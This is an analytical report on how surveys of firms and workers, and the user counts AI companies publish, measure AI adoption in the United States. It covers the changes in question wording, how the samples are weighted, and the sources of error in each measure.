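The Census Bureau's survey is voluntary, and most firms don't answer it. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported a response rate of about 16 percent for the winter of 2023–24. Two years later it was around 10 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Bureau adjusts its weights for nonresponse by state, sector and size, but it uses only three size classes. The top class starts at 20 employees, so a firm with 25 employees gets the same size adjustment as one with 25,000.

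This coarse adjustment introduces little error into the national rate. Firms with 250 or more employees made up 2.2 percent of responses in late 2025 but 0.9 percent of all firms. Their adoption rate is less than 20 points above the national one, so even with no correction, their overrepresentation would raise the national rate by only about 0.2 points. A larger risk is that firms interested in AI may be more or less willing to respond than other firms. Because nine in ten firms don't respond, a 5-point difference in AI use between them and responding firms would put the published rate off by 4.5 points, and the responses would not show the error.

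The core question is whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. About 10 to 11 percent of respondents chose "do not know" at the end of 2025, and the Census Bureau keeps them in the denominator. Leaving them out would raise the reported rate from 18 percent to 20 percent. If all of them worked at firms that used AI, the true rate would be 28 or 29 percent. When the Census Bureau tested the question in 2023, some respondents in finance or accounting didn't know their company's technical plans. Bonney and colleagues write that the most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI.

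### From production to any business function

Until November 17, 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI use "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10 to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed economists treat the change as a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition while leaving the others nearly the same.

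A government shutdown also stopped data collection for six weeks around the time the survey changed, and real adoption could have risen during the gap. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend of 4.4 points a year to the last year or so of the old series, which implies growth of only half a point in six weeks.

The Census Bureau also added a long supplement of AI questions on the same day. It told firms to allow about 20 minutes for the version with the supplement (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025) and about 10 minutes for the ordinary version (U.S. Census Bureau, *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4*, 2025). The extra questions might have raised the reported rate by reminding people of uses they would otherwise forget. However, the first panel to receive the supplement, in November, was also the first to go without it, in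 February, and Kent Applied's table shows a rate for that panel of 17.3 percent with the supplement and 17.5 percent without it. The new wording therefore accounts for nearly all of the 7-point jump.

The pattern across industries supports the same conclusion. According to Allen, the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 47 percent, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159 percent, in manufacturing. These figures imply that the manufacturing rate rose from about 5 to 12 percent. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot for advertising copy but not on the factory floor would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

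The change improved the estimate of how many firms use AI but made it harder to measure the trend. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it would end the bureau's ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025. If the bureau had asked a random half of the firms the old question and the other half the new one for a few months, it could have used the ratio of the two rates to convert one series to the other.

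### The European comparison

The St. Louis Fed economists used the main European survey of firms to estimate what share of US firms would report using AI if asked a broad question. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates the survey in 32 countries. Firms with at least ten employees see a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and report whether they use any of them for any purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organizing business processes, 23 percent for accounting and 21 percent for production. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

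In early 2025, about 7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. If the European relationship held in the United States, 34 percent would have used AI for some purpose. By October 2025, the production rate had reached 10 percent, which gives a prediction of 45.4 percent, compared with 17 percent in responses to the new question.

The European survey's omission of the smallest firms seems to explain little of the shortfall, since dropping firms with fewer than ten employees from the BTOS makes little difference. The economists put more weight on the European survey's list of technologies, which may remind respondents of uses that one general question misses.

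The two production categories may also not have been equivalent. European firms could assign marketing or accounting to separate headings. An American advertising agency that drafted copy with a chatbot was using AI to produce its service, so it could answer yes even to the old question. Allen's figures imply a rate of about 23 percent for professional services under the old wording, far above the rate for manufacturing. If the categories did differ, the old American question already captured much of what Europeans report under other headings, and multiplying by five overstates what is missing. The 45 percent figure is especially uncertain because only two European countries, Austria and Sweden, had production rates above 7 percent to support the extrapolation. The European data show convincingly that the old BTOS question was too narrow, but they don't reliably show how large the correction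 should be.

### Asking about workers' tasks

The supplement gives better evidence on wording because the same firms answered several questions about AI. The Census Bureau collected about 117,000 responses between November 17, 2025, and February 8, 2026. The supplement included the core question and also asked about 15 business functions, from finance to customer service, and about workers' use of AI in their tasks.

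*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for work-related tasks at 23 percent of firms. Weighted by employment, the rates were 32 and 41 percent. Some respondents thus reported that their business did not use AI but its workers did. Others reported use by the business but not by workers, as might happen with an automated pricing system. The share of firms with either kind of use must therefore be above 23 percent but no higher than 41 percent, the sum of the two firm-weighted rates.

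Of the firms that used AI in any business function, 57 percent used it in three or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent).

### Asking executives

The SBU surveys fewer and larger firms, and its respondents are more senior. The Atlanta Fed identifies possible participants from public and commercial sources, then telephones to confirm their position and company. About 70 percent of respondents are chief executives, chief financial officers or other senior managers. Respondents are not paid. Yotzov and colleagues regard this as a strength because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80 percent of respondents in one study.

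In November 2025, 1,032 executives reported whether their firms used any of seven kinds of technology: autonomous vehicles, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, robotics, text generation with LLMs, visual content creation, and "other". The share of firms using at least one was 78 percent when weighted by employment and 69.4 percent when each firm counted equally.

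That figure is easy to confuse with the four-country average of 69 percent that Yotzov and colleagues report for nearly 6,000 firms. They combined the SBU with similar panels run by the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. National rates ranged from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

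Yotzov and colleagues checked their panels against national statistics and found a close match. This is good evidence that the executives represent business in general and know their own sales and employment. It doesn't validate their answers about AI, because there is no official total to compare them with.

Surveys that reach the largest organizations give even higher rates. Nearly nine in ten respondents to the McKinsey survey reported regular use. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, and Benaich notes that 36 percent of them worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

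### How far reweighting closes the gap

Weighting by employment requires the adoption rate in each size class and that class's share of jobs. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated BTOS rates for seven size classes, averaged over the six surveys to October 4, 2026. Allen gives the shares of firms and jobs for four broader classes, so the table combines Willison's four smallest classes into one, using the simple average of their rates, which ranged from 21.1 to 23.8 percent.

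| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share of SBU sample | BTOS adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 38.2% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

Weighting the BTOS rates by the share of firms gives 23 percent, which matches the average of the published national rates for those six surveys. Weighting them by jobs gives 34 percent:

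0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34

With the SBU's mix of firm sizes, the result is about 30 percent. The comparable SBU figure, which counts each responding firm once, is 69.4 percent and dates from almost a year earlier.

Reweighting the size classes can't raise the BTOS rate above 40.7 percent, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component. That ceiling is just over half of the SBU's 78 percent.

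The same method gives a rough check on the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate of 32 percent for the previous winter. According to Willison, about 30 percent of firms with 250 or more employees were then using AI. Smaller firms averaged just under 18 percent, so weighting by jobs gives between about 25 percent (0.56 × 30 + 0.44 × 18) and 30 percent. The official figure is higher because the bureau weights each firm by its own workforce, and adoption keeps rising with size among firms with 250 or more employees, reaching 50 to 60 percent at very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The 32 percent is therefore plausible, and the 34 percent for October 2026 is probably 2 to 7 points too low.

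The effect of weighting also varies over time. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found that fewer than 6 percent of the 850,000 firms in a 2018 Census survey used AI, but just over 18 percent did when weighted by employment. Weighting tripled the rate in 2018, when AI use was concentrated in very large firms. It now multiplies the rate by about 1.8.

A comparison within size classes is harder on Allen's explanation, because weights can't affect it. Allen reports that LLM adoption in the SBU was similar in all classes below 250 employees. Call that common rate *x* and the rate at larger firms *y*. The SBU's published LLM rates are 46.4 percent with firms counted equally and about 54 percent weighted by employment:

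0.726*x* + 0.274*y* = 46.4

0.438*x* + 0.562*y* = 54

The solution is about 39 percent for smaller firms and 66 percent for larger ones. The BTOS rates for AI of every kind were about 18 and 30 percent at that time. Executives reported more than twice as much use at firms of similar size.

### Wording, small uses and who answers

The published rates allow a rough division of the 60-point gap. Each row of this table changes one more feature of the measure.

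| Measure, winter of 2025–26 | Rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, firms counted equally | 18% | |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | 32% | +14 |
| Census supplement, workers' tasks | 41% | +9 |
| SBU, LLMs only | 54% | +13 |
| SBU, any of seven technologies | 78% | +24 |

Weighting accounts for about a quarter of the gap, though taking the steps in a different order would change their sizes somewhat. Allen is probably wrong that weighting matters most, although it does matter. The same objection applies to the St. Louis Fed economists, who also attribute much of the difference between executive surveys and the BTOS to weighting.

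The wording of the questions probably matters more. Asking about workers' tasks rather than the business adds 9 points within a single survey, and asking about the SBU's full list rather than just LLMs adds 24. A warehouse company with robots counts toward the SBU's 78 percent even if nobody there has used a chatbot. The BTOS question also covers every kind of AI, but its 2025 examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, so a warehouse manager might not think to count robots.

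Respondents must also decide whether a small use is worth reporting. Bonney and colleagues warned that firms may leave out incidental uses and may not know about AI inside software they buy. They considered the BTOS useful partly because it probably reflects more direct and significant use. Allen suggests that respondents may still read the question as being about that kind of use, even after the wording changed.

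Executives seem to count much smaller uses. More than two-thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI themselves, close to the 69 percent who say their firms use it. At a small company, a chief executive who drafts letters with a chatbot may be the only user, but can still report that the firm uses AI. In the SBU, the most common answer on frequency was up to one hour a week, given by 35 percent of respondents.

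The two surveys also reach different people. The Census Bureau usually writes to a company-wide email address it has from earlier surveys, and whoever answers for an employer of 5,000 can't know what every department does. Allen treats the rate of "do not know" answers as a sign that missing knowledge is not the main problem, but that rate leaves out people who are unaware of AI use and confidently answer no. The supplement suggests that such answers, whether wrong or based on a narrow reading of the question, are common enough to matter.

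Executives may now overstate their firms' use of AI because of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Allen points out that this pressure has probably reversed. When chatbots first appeared, many companies worried about security and had reason to play down their use. By 2025, senior managers had reason to present their firms as modern and efficient. Nobody has measured how much this affects the survey results.

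Its effect would appear mainly in the 13-point gap between the supplement's rate and the SBU's LLM rate, as would the effects of differences in who answers and who agrees to take part. Chance plays a smaller role. The LLM rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points, because only about 280 of the SBU's respondents came from firms with 250 or more employees, which carry over half the weight. The Atlanta Fed could separate the remaining causes by giving the BTOS question to a random half of the executives it surveys. If they still reported far more use than Census respondents at firms of the same size, wording could not be the reason.

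### The slowdown that wasn't

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", based on BTOS data. It showed six-survey averages for seven size classes. The average for firms with 250 or more employees peaked at around 14 percent in July and fell to about 12 percent by late August.

About 440 firms of that size respond to each survey, so a single reading has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and an average of six surveys has one of about 0.7 points. A 2-point fall is more than chance would usually produce in a line chosen beforehand, but it is less surprising in a line picked from seven because it fell furthest from its peak. The chart also did not show that the Census Bureau began collecting data from a new sample on July 14, 2025, just as the line turned down. Some of the apparent fall may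 reflect differences between the large firms in the old and new samples.

The old series ended within weeks, so later data can't show whether large firms really cut back their use of AI in production. Their overall use did not decline for long, if it declined at all. About 30 percent of large firms reported using AI when the survey first asked the broader question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the figure at 37 percent in the spring, and Willison's average for early October was 40.7 percent.

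### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

The series has since had a second break in wording. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged, but it changed the BTOS questionnaire from October 19. The new question reads, "In the last two weeks, did this business use Super Intelligence or SI ..."

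The examples have also changed since November 2025, from techniques such as machine learning to business uses, including "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding" and "SI-powered forecasting or pricing".

These changes could push the rate in opposite directions. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a business owner who skips the bracketed explanation could reasonably answer no. But the practical examples may remind other owners of uses they would have overlooked.

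Kent Applied's table shows a rate of 24.6 percent in the last survey before the wording changed, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the two surveys with the new wording. These three readings came from three different panels, so the drop to 24.2 percent is weak evidence that the new term confused some firms. The two new readings were 2.4 and 2.6 points higher than the same panels' answers 12 weeks earlier. In the six surveys before the change, the 12-week rise ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 points and averaged 2.5.

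Growth therefore continued at its earlier pace, and the new wording can't have changed the national rate by several points unless adoption happened to speed up or slow down at the same time. Two readings wouldn't reveal an effect of a point or less, or a larger drop caused by the term but offset by the new examples. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent and then rose to 25.3, but sector figures are too noisy, and the 27.6 too far above the readings before it, to attribute the fall to the wording.

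### Errors in level and in growth

The size of the error in the level depends on what the survey is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the share of firms where anyone uses AI for work, the BTOS rate for the winter of 2025–26 was at least 5 points too low, since 23 percent of firms reported use by workers. The old question, which gave a rate of about 10 percent, captured less than half of these firms.

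As a measure of the share of jobs at firms that use AI, the unweighted BTOS rate was 14 points too low by the survey's own definition of use and 23 points too low by a broader definition that counts use in workers' tasks. The SBU's 78 percent may be accurate if use includes robots and an executive spending half an hour a week with a chatbot, but it is almost certainly too high as a measure of substantial use. For chatbots and similar tools, the share is probably about 41 to 54 percent.

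The largest error in measuring growth comes from ignoring the November 2025 change in wording. Comparing a rate of 10 percent in October 2025 with 25 percent a year later gives a gain of 15 points. With the wording held constant, the rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, or about 8 points a year.

When the question's wording stays the same, the BTOS measures growth in AI use more reliably than its level. Under the old question, the rate rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent. The pace under the new question is 8 points a year, about twice as fast, but the points gained each year on an S-curve depend partly on the level already reached. In the logistic curve that Griliches used, speed is the yearly change in ln(P/(1 − P)) if the ceiling is 100 percent, which comes to 0.56 under the old wording and 0.50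 under the new one. The Census Bureau's broader question therefore raised the measured level by about 70 percent but barely changed the estimated speed of diffusion.

Firms' forecasts were also fairly close to the rates later reported. In the winter supplement, 22 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the BTOS rate averaged 20.8 percent from May to mid-July. The growth figures could still be too high if respondents have become more willing to count small uses of AI, which would raise the rate even if firms' actual use had not changed.

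Short-term changes in trend are the least reliable. Poleg's fitted trend steepened in late August 2024 and Apollo's line turned down in July 2025, both within weeks of the Census Bureau's annual change of sample. The SBU can't show when such changes occurred, because by April 2026 the Atlanta Fed had asked its AI adoption questions only once.

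## Surveys of workers

Workers usually know whether they used a chatbot last week, so surveying them avoids a problem with surveys of firms, which depend on one person's knowledge of what everyone else at the company does. The main weakness of worker surveys is that the workers who respond may use AI more than those who don't respond.

### How the RPS works

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the RPS through Qualtrics, a survey company with an online panel of about 15 million people. Panel members earn roughly two dollars for completing the questionnaire. About 5,000 do so each quarter, and Qualtrics chooses whom to invite so that respondents resemble the population in age, sex, education, income and several other characteristics. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that Qualtrics drops anyone who answers in less than half the typical time or won't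 promise honest answers. Qualtrics staff then remove about 10 percent of responses because they look suspicious.

The RPS is modeled on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the official household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. It uses the CPS's wording for questions about jobs and runs at about the same time of the month, so the economists can compare the two surveys and correct the RPS sample where it differs.

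They make the correction by raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats until the weighted sample matches the population on all of them. For example, a sample of 100 people might have 35 women with degrees, 25 women without, 15 men with degrees and 25 men without, while the population is half women and 40 percent graduates. Raking first gives each woman a weight of 50/60 and each man a weight of 50/40. This balances the sexes but leaves too many graduates. The next step lowers the graduates' weights and raises everyone else's, which slightly upsets the balance of the sexes. Repeating the two steps shrinks both errors.

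| | Women | With degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 60% | 50% |
| After adjusting for sex | 50% | 47.9% |
| After adjusting for degrees | 48.3% | 40% |
| After adjusting for sex again | 50% | 40.3% |
| Population | 50% | 40% |

For the 2024 surveys, the economists matched 295 categories this way, including occupations and employment rates.

The RPS also closely matches official figures for employment, hours, earnings, job tenure and working from home. Even before weighting, 73 percent of respondents in late 2024 had jobs, compared with 74 percent in the CPS. In the latest surveys, the occupational mix has a correlation with the CPS of 0.85 before weighting and 1.00 after, but the second figure is weaker evidence because the weights include occupation and would produce a near-perfect match with almost any sample.

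None of these checks can show that respondents use AI as much as similar people outside the panel. Suppose that 60 percent of young female graduates who join online panels use AI at work, but only 50 percent of those who don't join do. Raking gives young female graduates the right weight in the total, but the estimate for the whole group is still 60 percent. There is a hint of such a difference in the 2024 surveys, where computing, mathematics and statistics was the most overrepresented field of study among respondents with degrees, and weighting did little to correct the mix of fields.

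As a more direct check, Bick and colleagues report that the RPS rate for ChatGPT use was close to the rate in a 2024 survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put the same question to a different company's panel in early 2026 and found that 43 percent of US workers used generative AI, almost exactly the RPS rate. This agreement is weaker evidence because both panels recruit online and could overstate use by the same amount.

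### A steady rise and a sudden drop

The next table combines two RPS series, both from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026). *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their jobs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives the share of all work hours that respondents think generative AI saved. The last row comes from Harvard University's tracker.

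| Survey | Use generative AI for work | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 2.1% |

The 4.7-point drop in August 2026 is hard to explain. Each survey includes about 3,500 workers, so with simple random samples the standard error of the change between two surveys would be about 1.2 points. Weighting makes the true error larger, but the drop is still unlikely to be due to chance.

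It is also unlikely that so many workers gave up AI, because use rose in surveys by the polling company Gallup, which asks about AI of any kind. In February 2026, 50 percent of the 23,717 employees surveyed used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 13 percent used it daily (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). By August, the rates were 53 and 16 percent (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The RPS rate fell by 2.9 points over the same six months.

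A change in who took the August survey could explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that more people now use AI inside other software and don't think of it as generative AI, which the RPS defines with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. But that shift would more likely cause a gradual decline than a sudden one.

Question order has also affected the reported rate of use. The RPS used to ask whether people had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. In August 2025, Bick and colleagues measured the effect of this order by asking a randomly chosen group about use first. In that group, 88.4 percent said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6 percent under the old order, and reported use was higher too. Under the old order, some people may have denied knowing about AI in the hope of a shorter questionnaire.

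The economists responded by raising their 2024 figures by 5 to 6 points. An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts work use in August 2024 at 28.0 percent, while the current series puts it at 33.3 percent. Comparing the early figure with the one for May 2026 therefore shows growth of 17 points, instead of the 12 points in the current series.

### Daily users and occasional users

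Much of the disagreement among surveys of workers comes from differences in how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user. In the November 2025 RPS, 41 percent of workers reported using AI at work at all, but only 12 percent reported using it daily.

Gallup's widest measure counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year. Nearly half of employed adults met that standard in fall 2025, while about a quarter used AI at least a few times a week and 12 percent used it daily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Allen contrasts the RPS's 12 percent with a Gallup figure of 8 percent, but the Gallup figure dates from mid-2025. In fall, when the RPS found 12 percent, Gallup did too.

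*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of workers using generative AI at work in the mid-to-high 30 percent range at the end of 2025. Allen adds that 33 percent of the users in their survey used it daily, or about 12 percent of all workers.

The highest rate comes from a March 2026 household survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, such as writing or searching for information. Of those users, 24 percent had used it every day in the past week, 46 percent on some days and 30 percent not at all. These groups make up about 13, 25 and 17 percent of all workers.

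| Survey | Date | Kind of AI | Daily | Weekly | Widest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | November 2025 | Generative | 12% | 35%, at least once in the past week | 41%, use it for their job |
| Gallup | Fall 2025 | Any | 12% | About 25%, a few times a week | 46%, a few times a year |
| Hartley and colleagues | End of 2025 | Generative | About 12% | | Mid-to-high 30s |
| Gallup | February 2026 | Any | 13% | 28%, a few times a week | 50%, a few times a year |
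| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Any | 13% | 38.5%, at least once in the past week | 55%, any of 11 tasks |

The surveys nearly agree on daily use. They also agree on use in the past week, since the Census rate of 38.5 percent lies between the RPS rates for November 2025 and May 2026. The latter was 39.2 percent, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

The surveys differ most on people who use AI less than once a week, who make up about 6 percent of workers in the RPS and 16 or 17 percent in the Census survey. The RPS question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", sounds like it is about a habit, so someone who tried a chatbot twice last year might answer no. The same person might still report having used AI to write a letter when shown the Census survey's list of tasks, which also helps people remember. The Census survey also defines AI more broadly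 and includes voice recognition among its examples.

Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) cites a lower estimate from the Pew Research Center of roughly one in five workers for October 2025. The figure is lower because Pew counted only people who said at least some of their work was done with AI, which leaves out those who use it only a little.

An earlier Census question asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, for any purpose. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives a rate of 57 percent for June 2025. The slightly lower rate for workers in March 2026 doesn't show that use fell, because a household rate can exceed the rate for individuals. If each of two adults has an independent 35 percent chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent.

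### Use by task

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues use four RPS surveys, from August 2025 to May 2026, to find out which tasks nearly 14,000 workers do with generative AI. Respondents typed in a job title, and software helped match it to a standard occupation. They then saw the ten activities rated most important for that occupation in O*NET, a government-sponsored database of about 2,000 work activities. Workers selected the activities they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI then marked the ones it regularly helped with.

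A task's adoption rate is the share of people performing it who use generative AI for it. Two in five tasks had rates above 20 percent, but fewer than 3 percent had rates above 50 percent and none exceeded 70. The highest rate, 61 percent, was for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using generative AI to drive trucks or present menus.

Rates of AI use were higher for occupations than for tasks because people in the same occupation use AI for different tasks. Four in five occupations had rates above 20 percent, and about one in six had rates above 70 percent. The rate was 87 percent among computer and information research scientists.

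Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains only about 11 percent of the variation in use, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. Experience may be part of the reason. People who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, although the economists acknowledge that keener people may simply have started earlier. If experience does lead people to use AI for more tasks, intensity could keep growing after breadth levels off.

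These rates are not weighted by time, so a task that takes ten minutes a week counts as much as one that takes up most of the week. They also exclude tasks outside an occupation's top ten. Conversation records from AI companies, which rarely include the user's occupation, produce a quite different ranking of tasks.

### Exposure scores as a proxy

Many researchers use exposure scores, which predict how much AI could help with the work in each occupation. For one widely used set, published in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues judged whether language models could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. Because these scores measure AI's potential, they are only a proxy for how workers use it.

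Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with actual adoption. Across occupations, the scores explained from less than 1 percent to 53 percent of the variation in adoption. The weakest was a 2018 score for machine learning, which predates modern chatbots. Scores are much worse at predicting which individual workers use AI. Occupation itself explains less than 18 percent of the variation among workers, and the two exposure scores tested this way explained less than 9 percent.

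To find the largest errors, the economists fitted a line relating adoption to one of the Eloundou scores. The line gives an adoption rate of 54 percent for receptionists and information clerks, but the actual rate was 7.6 percent. The 54 percent reflects the average relationship between score and adoption, not a forecast by Eloundou and colleagues.

Other clerical jobs also fell far short of their predicted rates, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rate was 17 percent for medical secretaries, against a predicted 61, and 18 percent for bank tellers, against a predicted 52. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules and standardized procedures limit AI use in such jobs, and that some of these workers may lack the skills or incentives to adopt it.

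There is more reason to doubt the gaps where adoption exceeded the prediction. The adoption rate for construction equipment operators was 61 percent, compared with a predicted 20 percent, and the economists suggest that workers with more autonomy find uses the scores don't capture. But they include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 11 points. Picking the widest gaps from a long list also favors occupations with large chance errors, and some members of a paid panel may misstate their jobs.

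### Hours of use and time saved

RPS respondents who used generative AI in the past week also estimate how long they used it and how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. AI-assisted hours rose from 4.1 percent of all work hours in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in May 2026, mostly because of new users. Dividing each share by the adoption rate shows that the average user spent about 13 percent of working time with AI at the start of that period and 14 percent at the end. The FRED Blog, however, concludes from the rise in AI-assisted hours that existing users were relying on AI more heavily.

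The U.S. Census Bureau asked nearly the same question about time saved. Among workers who had used AI in the past week, 25 percent said it saved less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four hours and 15 percent more than four. Another 10 percent saved no time and 3 percent needed extra time. Using the midpoint of each range, and five hours for the open-ended one, gives an average saving of about 1.9 hours. Spread over all workers and a 38-hour week, this comes to 1.9 percent of work hours, close to the RPS figure.

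That result depends heavily on the top group. If its members saved eight hours on average, the total would be 2.3 percent of work hours, and 15 percent of users would account for about half of the time saved.

The two surveys agree, but both rely on the same kind of guess, so their agreement doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Few people keep track of how long they spend with a chatbot. Between May and August 2026, reported use fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent of work hours while reported savings barely changed. Either AI came to save about 15 percent more time per hour of use within those three months, or the answers are imprecise.

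Respondents must also imagine a week without AI. A worker who uses AI to write a report that nobody would otherwise have written may say it saved four hours, although it freed no time. Such cases may be fairly common, since Epoch AI found that 21 percent of employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks had started new tasks because of it.

The question also does not cover whether workers turn the time they save into output. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing. But in a May 2026 Gallup survey of employees of organizations with AI, 65 percent said AI had improved their productivity and only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization worked. Estimates of national productivity gains based on reported time savings have all of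 these weaknesses.

### Use that employers don't see

Workers can report AI use that their employers haven't approved or don't know about. Allen cites workplace surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found a fair amount of this use, but doubts that it still explains much of the gap between surveys of firms and workers, since executives now report such high adoption. This is a good argument about whether a firm uses AI at all, but a weaker one about how many people use it, because an executive who knows about the marketing department's subscription may not know that accountants use personal accounts.

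Gallup's figures give a rough lower bound on AI use outside official programs. In February 2026, 50 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 41 percent said their organization had adopted it. Even if everyone in that 41 percent used AI, at least 9 percent of all employees used it without reporting that their employer had adopted it. In August, 53 percent used AI and 49 percent reported adoption, so the minimum fell to 4 percent.

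The true figure is probably well above the minimum, since some employees of organizations with AI never use it. If three-quarters of the employees at these organizations used AI in August, the figure would be 16 percent. Some of this use is approved, because some employers allow AI without providing it and some employees don't know what their organization has adopted.

Workers who use AI against their employer's rules may also hide it from pollsters, which would make worker surveys underestimate AI use. They have less reason to hide it in an online questionnaire with no link to their employer.

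### How large the errors are

The RPS and the Census survey put the share of workers who used AI in the past week at 35 to 39 percent between November 2025 and May 2026. Each RPS figure has a random error of around 2 points either way. The RPS figures are probably too high because the survey uses an online panel. The Census rate covers more kinds of AI and was no higher than the RPS rate two months later, so a Census question limited to generative AI would probably have given a lower rate. The difference might be a few points, but nobody has measured it. It could be larger than this comparison suggests if people who are comfortable online are more likely to answer either survey.

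Unrecognized use, by contrast, lowers survey estimates. Bick and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software. That is true if the goal is to measure all use of generative AI, but not if it is to measure only deliberate use, for which the panel's bias may matter more.

Mixing up thresholds produces much larger errors. The Census survey alone gives rates of 13 percent for daily use, 38.5 percent for use in the past week and 55 percent for any use. Exposure scores can be even further off for a single occupation, by as much as 46 points for receptionists.

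Recent growth is also uncertain. From November 2025 to August 2026, the RPS rate for work fell by 0.2 points, while Gallup's widest measure rose by 7 points and its daily measure by 4. The BTOS rate for firms also rose, so the RPS probably understates growth over this period. Reported time savings are more likely to overstate than understate the hours freed for other work, because they include time saved on work that people would not have done without AI.

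## User counts and conversation records from AI companies

AI companies' servers log every message, so the companies can measure use without the problems of memory and wording that affect surveys. But a study of diffusion has to estimate people, jobs and hours of work from the accounts and text in those logs, and most of the errors arise in that conversion.

### What a billion weekly users means

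A weekly active user is an account or device that used a service at least once in seven days, and a monthly active user is one that used it at least once in a month. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot every day and another 400 use it on one random day every four weeks. The same behavior then gives the service about 114 daily, 200 weekly and 500 monthly active users.

Comparisons of user counts often ignore whether the counts are weekly or monthly. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News in Data, compares that time in its headline with the eight and a half years Facebook took. Facebook's billion, in 2012, was a monthly count, which is easier to reach than a weekly one, so the comparison understates ChatGPT's lead.

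OpenAI reports weekly active users for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) put the count at 700 million for July 2025, and it reached 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users", a figure that covered more than ChatGPT and had no stated period. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reported over 1 billion weekly active users for ChatGPT alone.

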